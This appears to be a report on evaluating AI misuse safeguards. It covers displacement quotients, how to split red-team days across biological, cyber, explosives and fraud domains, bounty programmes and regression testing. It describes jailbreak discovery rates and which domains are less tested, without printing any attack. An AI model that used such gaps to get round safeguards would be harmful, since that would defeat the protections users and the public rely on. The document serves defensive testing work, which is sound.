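Suppose a developer strengthens its safeguards against malware. Malware reports fall from 200 to 100, phishing reports rise from 100 to 120, and reports in an unrelated category stay at 1,000. Dividing the malware and phishing counts by 1,000 gives a numerator of 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 and a denominator of 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. The quotient is −0.2, so the rise in phishing reports offset a fifth of the fall in malware reports.

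Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, reproduce Bowers and Johnson's guide to reading the result:

| Quotient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Diffusion was greater than the direct effect |
| Between 0 and 1 | Some diffusion, but less than the direct effect |
| 0 | Neither displacement nor diffusion |
| Between −1 and 0 | Some displacement, but less than the direct effect |
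| Near −1 | Displacement cancelled the benefit |
| Below −1 | The measure did more harm than good |

The quotient is a ratio, so a tiny success and a large one can have the same value. Bowers and Johnson's total net effect gives the number of incidents prevented. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes the formula, which in the same notation is:

net effect = (A₀ × C₁/C₀ − A₁) + (B₀ × C₁/C₀ − B₁)

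In the malware example, this is 100 − 20 = 80 fewer reports. If phishing does much more or less damage than malware, the developer should weight the two parts by severity.

#### Choosing the categories

The control category matters because AI use is growing. If reports in the unrelated category had risen from 1,000 to 1,200, the rise in phishing reports from 100 to 120 would only have matched that growth rate, and the quotient would be zero.

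The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* allows the buffer to be other targets, methods or kinds of crime instead of a place, as long as there is a logical reason to expect offenders to switch to them. It also recommends a buffer of similar size to the target and warns against one that other measures affect. For example, a developer that strengthened its phishing filter in the same month as the safeguard being evaluated couldn't use phishing as the buffer.

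Ratcliffe and Breen warn against drawing the buffer as a ring of fixed width around the target, because the ring may include places offenders wouldn't go, such as the far side of a river. In AI misuse, the barrier is often skill. Few people who write malware could switch to growing pathogens, so biology would be a poor buffer for a malware safeguard, and an older model from the same company would be a better one. The Center suggests using several buffers, which lets a developer count a rise in one separately from a fall in another.

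#### What could mislead a developer

A developer can track more than the three counts.

| What to track | What it could show | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse reports in each domain | Moves between domains | A new classifier that finds more misuse, so reports rise while misuse falls |
| What people ask after a refusal | Rewording or a change of domain | People who leave for another model but appear to have given up |
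| Misuse of the company's older models | Moves to weaker safeguards | An older model losing users for other reasons |
| New accounts linked to banned ones | Returns after a ban | Better disguises, which make returns look rarer |
| Other developers' records | Moves to competitors | People who used both models from the start |
| Fraud losses, malware samples and police reports | Changes in actual harm | Crime trends unrelated to AI |

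The developer should keep an unchanged copy of its old classifier and run it on conversations from before and after the safeguard was strengthened. Otherwise, a difference in how much misuse the classifiers detect can be mistaken for a change in how much occurs.

An evaluator should also check that misuse in the target category fell before calculating the quotient. If malware and phishing reports both rose from 100 to 120 while the control stayed the same, the quotient would be +1. That would look like a strong spread of the safeguard's benefits, even though misuse rose in both categories.

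Small counts also make the estimate uncertain. If reports arrive at random, the rise of 20 in phishing has a margin of error of about plus or minus 30, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 10 to a rise of about 50. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because one person can generate many reports.

A quotient near zero could also mean that attackers moved somewhere the developer didn't count. Use of a downloaded open-weight model, for example, generates no reports. Of the measures in the table, only outside measures of harm, such as fraud losses, could reflect what those attackers do.

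For common, less severe harms, a developer could get better evidence by applying the stronger safeguard to a random half of accounts for a month and comparing how often people in each half switch to another domain or an older model. This would still miss people who move to other companies, and some blocked people would open new accounts in the half without the stronger safeguard.

Such a trial would be reckless for biological weapons, and the quotient wouldn't help either, because serious attempts are so rare that a change from two reports to one means almost nothing. So the developer has to rely mostly on the estimate it made beforehand and on repeating its red-team tests as its own model and the alternatives change.

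## Dividing red-teaming effort between harm domains

A red team should spend each extra day in the harm domain where that day prevents the most harm. That domain is often neither the deadliest nor the easiest to break. A team that has already spent two months on biology may find little in another day. It may find a weakness in fraud within an hour, but fixing it may prevent little harm if fraudsters can use another model.

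A sensible order of work is:

1. Run cheap automated attacks against every domain, including those that the company's safety framework doesn't list.
2. Bring every domain up to a minimum level, so that the model refuses blatant requests and resists well-known public jailbreaks, and give each domain at least a few days of expert attention.
3. Divide most of the experts' time according to how much harm one more day would prevent in each domain.
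4. Keep some expert time in reserve for surprises.
5. Retest every domain whenever a new version comes out.

The automated sweep needn't take long. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of attempts across ten domains and came out a week after Fable 5 launched. Random and expert search mostly found the same weak points in FAR.AI's tests, so a sweep is a reasonable guide to where experts should look. The sweep should use more than one kind of attack and include some harmless requests to check for excessive refusals.

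The reserve is for events like Amazon's report on Fable 5. The US government acted on the report three days after Fable 5 launched, and Anthropic spent about the next two weeks responding to it. Anthropic has since said it is creating a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and OpenAI has a similar rapid-response programme.

### Working out the split

For the third step, suppose each domain has one serious weakness. Finding and repairing it is worth w, and the team finds it at a rate of k per day, so the average search takes 1/k days. After t days, the chance that the team has found it is 1 − e^(−kt). The developer wants to divide a fixed number of days so as to maximise:

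Σ w(1 − e^(−kt))

The same formula applies if a domain has many weaknesses and the team finds a fraction k of the remaining ones each day. This assumption is probably more realistic, since the UK AI Security Institute kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

One more day in a domain adds about:

wk e^(−kt)

This falls as t grows, because the team has already found more of what there is to find. If another day is worth more in biology than in cyber, the developer can gain by moving a day from cyber to biology. The split is therefore best when one more day has the same value, λ, in every domain that gets any time. Setting the expression above equal to λ gives:

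t = (1/k) ln(wk/λ)

A domain gets no time if even its first day is worth less than λ. To find λ, the developer tries different values until the days add up to the total available.

Here is an invented example with 100 expert-days:

| Harm domain | w | k | Value of first day (wk) | Days | Value gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 61 | 70 |
| Cyber | 40 | 0.05 | 2 | 24 | 28 |
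| Explosives | 20 | 0.10 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Fraud | 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The total value is about 115, and λ is about 0.59. The first day is worth the same in biology, cyber and explosives, but biology gets far more time because the value of each additional day falls more slowly there. After 12 days, the team has a 70% chance of having found the weakness in explosives but only 21% in biology.

Other rules do worse with the same numbers:

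| Rule | Biological | Cyber | Explosives | Fraud | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal value | 61 | 24 | 12 | 3 | 115 |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 91 |
| Gravest domain first | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| Weakest domain first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5 |

After 25 days of red-teaming in each domain, another day is worth 1.2 in biology and less than 0.01 in fraud, so an equal split spends days on fraud that would be worth more in biology. The main advantage of an equal split is that it requires no estimates.

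Few people who favour fixing the weakest domain first would spend all 100 days on fraud, so the last rule is a little unfair to them. Under a milder version, the team moves on to the next-easiest domain once it has a 90% chance of having found the weakness. It then spends 12 days on fraud, 23 on explosives, 46 on cyber and the remaining 19 on biology, for a value of 91, about the same as equal shares. Under the equivalent version of "gravest domain first", the team spends all 100 days on biology, because reaching 90% there takes 115 days.

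The best split also depends on the total expert time available. A company with 200 expert hours, or 25 days, should spend about 16 days on biology, 6 on cyber and 3 on explosives. Under this rule, fraud gets no expert time until the company has about 55 days, so a company with a smaller budget relies on the sweep and the minimum level to protect against fraud.

### What a repair is worth

The value w combines several estimates:

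w = harm if attackers use the weakness × chance that they find and use it × share of the harm that doesn't move elsewhere × chance of repair

Cyber's w of 40 could come from a harm of 200, a 50% chance that attackers find the weakness, half the harm moving to other models, and an 80% chance of repair. If a better open-weight model then came out and three-quarters of the harm moved, w would fall to 20. Cyber's share would fall from 24 days to 14, and most of the freed time would go to biology.

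Displacement within the same model is harder to account for. Strengthening the explosives safeguards can even do more harm than good while the biology safeguards are weak, because attackers may switch to biology. The developer therefore has to compare whole plans instead of adding up the values of separate repairs.

A domain is more valuable to test when it shares weaknesses with other domains. If a jailbreak found in fraud has a 5% chance of also revealing the weakness in biology, w for fraud rises from 5 to 10, and its share rises from about 3 days to 6. Timm and colleagues found that jailbreaks built by their expert were more likely than random ones to work in three or more domains, so this probably matters more for expert work than for an automated sweep.

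#### Finding without repairing

Finding a jailbreak does not protect anyone until someone fixes the weakness it exploits. If the red team finds ten weaknesses a month and engineers can fix only five, the developer would do better to move some people from finding weaknesses to fixing them, or to checking that earlier fixes work.

OpenAI reports that it dealt with every finding from its four private red-teaming firms before releasing GPT-5.6. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer meets a demanding standard by adding new jailbreaks to its training data and updating its safeguards every 24 hours.

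Repairing only the reported jailbreak may not be enough. When American and British government testers found a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's detection methods, the company made broader changes instead of patching only that exploit. A broad repair can prevent much more harm than a narrow one, but it can also block more legitimate requests, and the developer should subtract that loss from w.

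#### A severity scale

Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks can help with some of these estimates. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each step meant four times the harm, one jailbreak at level 4 would do as much harm as 64 at level 1.

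A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would get level 0 because every scanner can detect it. The scale already accounts for some displacement, so a developer that uses it to set w shouldn't subtract that effect again.

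Developers can't use the scale to compare a cyber jailbreak with one for biology or fraud. The scale also grades a jailbreak after someone has found it, while a red team has to decide beforehand where to look. Developers could use the average severity of past findings in each domain, but they would still have to judge separately how bad each kind of harm is.

Red teams should also define a finding differently in each domain. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cyber, where a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of steps. A fraudster may need only one convincing message, so counting only universal jailbreaks would miss weaknesses that matter in fraud.

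### When the inputs are wrong

A team can estimate k from its own records, but the estimate will usually be rough. According to SC Media, participants in the bounty programme for Fable 5 made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreaks and two that worked on specific tasks. The 1,000 hours equal about 125 working days, so participants found roughly 0.016 task-specific jailbreaks per day. With only two findings, the true rate could be from about 0.002 to 0.06 per day. For universal jailbreaks, finding none gives an upper bound of about 0.024 per day.

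These rates apply to one group of people attacking one model. The UK institute's experts, who had inside information, were much faster against GPT-5.6.

A change in k can move the split in an unexpected direction. In the example, biology gets less time if it is either much easier or much harder to break:

| Discovery rate in biology (k) | Average search | Days biology gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 days | 36 |
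| 0.02 | 50 days | 61 |
| 0.005 | 200 days | 47 |
| 0.002 | 500 days | 21 |

The team will soon find an easy weakness and can then move on. If the weakness is extremely hard to find, the team will probably miss it even with all 100 days, and the time would do more good in another domain. A developer with very strong biology safeguards should therefore consider moving some of its red team to other domains, even if biology is still the gravest risk.

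Moderate errors in these estimates make little difference. If repairing biology safeguards were really worth 50 or 200 instead of 100, keeping the original split would lose less than 3% of the value that the best split could achieve. If k for biology were really 0.005, the loss would be about 2%.

Large errors about a neglected domain matter more. If fraud were worth 50 instead of the developer's estimate of 5, the original split would lose about 13%. Spending at least five days on every domain reduces this loss. The minimum lowers the total by only 0.3 if the estimates are right, and raises it by about 10 if fraud is worth 50.

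Holding back 15 of the 100 days as a reserve lowers the total from 115 to 105 if the team never uses them, which is a larger drop than the minimum causes. A developer should therefore set a date for releasing unused days and divide them between domains by the same rule.

### Testing to measure

A test meant to measure protection needs a different split. For this, statisticians use Neyman allocation, which assigns more samples to groups where results vary more. If W is a domain's weight in the overall figure and σ is the standard deviation of its results, the number of attempts for that domain is:

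n × Wσ ÷ ΣWσ

Here n is the total number of attempts, and the sum covers all domains. When each attempt either succeeds or fails, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. σ is largest when p is 50% and small when attacks almost always fail. The developer doesn't know p beforehand, but the automated sweep gives a first estimate.

For 1,000 attempts, using the values of w from the example as harm weights:

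| Harm domain | Success rate in the sweep | Attempts, equal weights | Attempts, weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 2% | 104 | 384 |
| Cyber | 10% | 224 | 329 |
| Explosives | 20% | 299 | 219 |
| Fraud | 50% | 373 | 68 |

With equal weights, fraud gets the most attempts, although it gets only three of the 100 days spent on finding weaknesses. The gain in precision is modest, since an equal split of 250 attempts per domain would need only about 16% more attempts in total to match it. Weighting by harm makes a larger difference, so the developer should first decide what the overall figure should represent.

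Neyman allocation minimises the error in the overall figure but can leave a single domain poorly measured. If the true success rate in biology is 2%, a team that makes 104 attempts there has a 12% chance of seeing no successes. A company that wants to report on biology separately also needs to set a minimum number of biology attempts.

The developer should also separate testing that looks for weaknesses from testing that measures how often attacks succeed. Experts looking for weaknesses follow promising leads, so their success rate exaggerates how often an ordinary attack works. Engineers should keep the requests used for measurement out of the safeguards' training data.

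### What developers test and pay for

Bounty programmes are the clearest public evidence of where developers want outsiders to look, and they strongly favour biology. In 2024, Anthropic offered rewards for universal jailbreaks in high-risk domains such as CBRN. Anthropic said its next programme, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested only CBRN classifiers. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) each offered a reward for a single jailbreak that would get a model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward.

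| Programme | Harm domain | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | High-risk domains such as CBRN | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | CBRN | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Biological | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Biological | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, from July 2026 | Cyber (Fable 5) | None |

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes an Anthropic programme that pays up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that get answers to a fixed set of harmful biological questions.

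Someone who finds a universal jailbreak for fraud has no comparable programme to report it to. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that covers hijacked AI agents, leaks of company secrets and ways around account bans. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI runs private campaigns for jailbreaks involving particular harms. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and it can fix them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), which compares seven companies, lists no programme at all for DeepSeek.

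Researchers can earn much more for reporting ordinary security flaws than for reporting jailbreaks. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports a maximum payout for security flaws that is more than three times OpenAI's reward for a biology jailbreak. OpenAI may also have to compete with other buyers for security flaws, so the higher payout doesn't necessarily mean it considers them more harmful. But the difference gives skilled researchers a financial reason to look for security flaws instead of jailbreaks.

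Independent contests can cover some of the gaps. Gray Swan's latest contest offers $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A developer could sponsor a category for a domain that its own bounties leave out.

#### Outside testers and automated attacks

Outside testing of GPT-5.6 also concentrated on biology and cyber. Four private firms tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI graded their jailbreaks separately for the two domains. It first checked whether a jailbreak worked on several examples, then tried promising ones on longer cyber tasks. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the second test is more realistic for cyber jailbreaks than for biological ones.

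Other testers specialise in one domain. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers biology, including whether the model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. A specialist can write better questions and judge the answers more accurately than a general red team. But if a company hires specialists only for biology, it will learn much more about the model's risks in biology than in any other domain.

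In biology, OpenAI is also testing for abilities that its models don't yet have. It wrote four scenarios involving novel biological threats and based six test tasks on them. Its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers used on those tasks.

OpenAI doesn't say how it divided its 700,000 GPU-hours of automated red-teaming between domains. It used several search methods but reports the results only for cyber tasks. Timm and colleagues write that developers have put the most effort into safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks, which fits the public record. Companies could be dividing their effort differently internally, since OpenAI also tests how its models respond to fraud and plans for violence.

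Developers may well be right to concentrate on biology and cyber. Those two domains get 85 of the 100 days in the invented example, but that split comes from comparing all four domains. A developer that never tests fraud can't know whether three days is enough.

### Where testing goes wrong

Teams may choose tasks because they are easy to grade. In many cyber tests, software can check whether the model completed the task, while grading a scam message requires judging whether it would fool anyone. Ease of grading can also affect which tasks teams choose within a domain. SC Media reports that in Anthropic's automated cyber tests, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time on Fable 5 and 56.6% on Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that the tasks were mostly simple, sometimes just encrypting files on a remote server, and didn't represent real use. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't measure how much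 either model would help with a serious attack.

Another mistake is to stop at the first success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered its full $25,000 only for the first universal jailbreak that cleared all five questions, with smaller awards for partial wins at OpenAI's discretion. Once someone had won, other researchers had much less reason to continue. The first jailbreak shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how many weaknesses they have.

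Two teams working separately can estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered. If one team finds 12, the other finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30. The teams have found 18 different jailbreaks, so about 12 are left. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

A developer can also go wrong by repairing one domain and assuming that the others haven't changed. Fable 5.1 improved on child safety under one kind of attack but got worse in most other domains. A new classifier may interfere with an old one, and retraining a model on biology refusals can change how it handles requests on other topics. Attackers may also move to other domains after the repair, so estimates of w made before it may be wrong.

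### Retesting at each release

Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods, a practice software engineers call regression testing. It also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attacking models, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Both are necessary, because a model can block every old jailbreak and still be vulnerable to new ones.

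A full retest could go like this:

1. Try every stored jailbreak, along with close variants, in every domain and not just the one where the team found it.
2. Repeat the automated sweep on both the old and the new version, using the same attacker, requests and judge.
3. Attack the new version with fresh requests and the latest methods.
4. Compare how often the two versions refuse harmless requests.
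5. Send experts to any domain that has become weaker, then recalculate how to divide the remaining time.

Retesting the old version with the current attacker avoids the problem in Franco's comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, where a stronger attacker could explain part of the difference. If the developer has already retired the old version, it should at least keep the old attacker and use it to test the new version.

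To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 5% to 10%, the sweep needs about 435 attempts on each version in each domain. Covering ten domains would take about 8,700 attempts across the two versions, which is small for an automated test.

With ten domains and the usual 5% significance threshold, the team would also get at least one false alarm about 40% of the time when nothing had changed. It should confirm any apparent change with a second test before moving experts.

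The team should also retest after changes to the classifiers around a model, because one meant to reduce false refusals in biology can also let harmful requests through. For a small change, the team can start with the stored jailbreaks and a short sweep of every domain, and run the full retest if either shows a problem.
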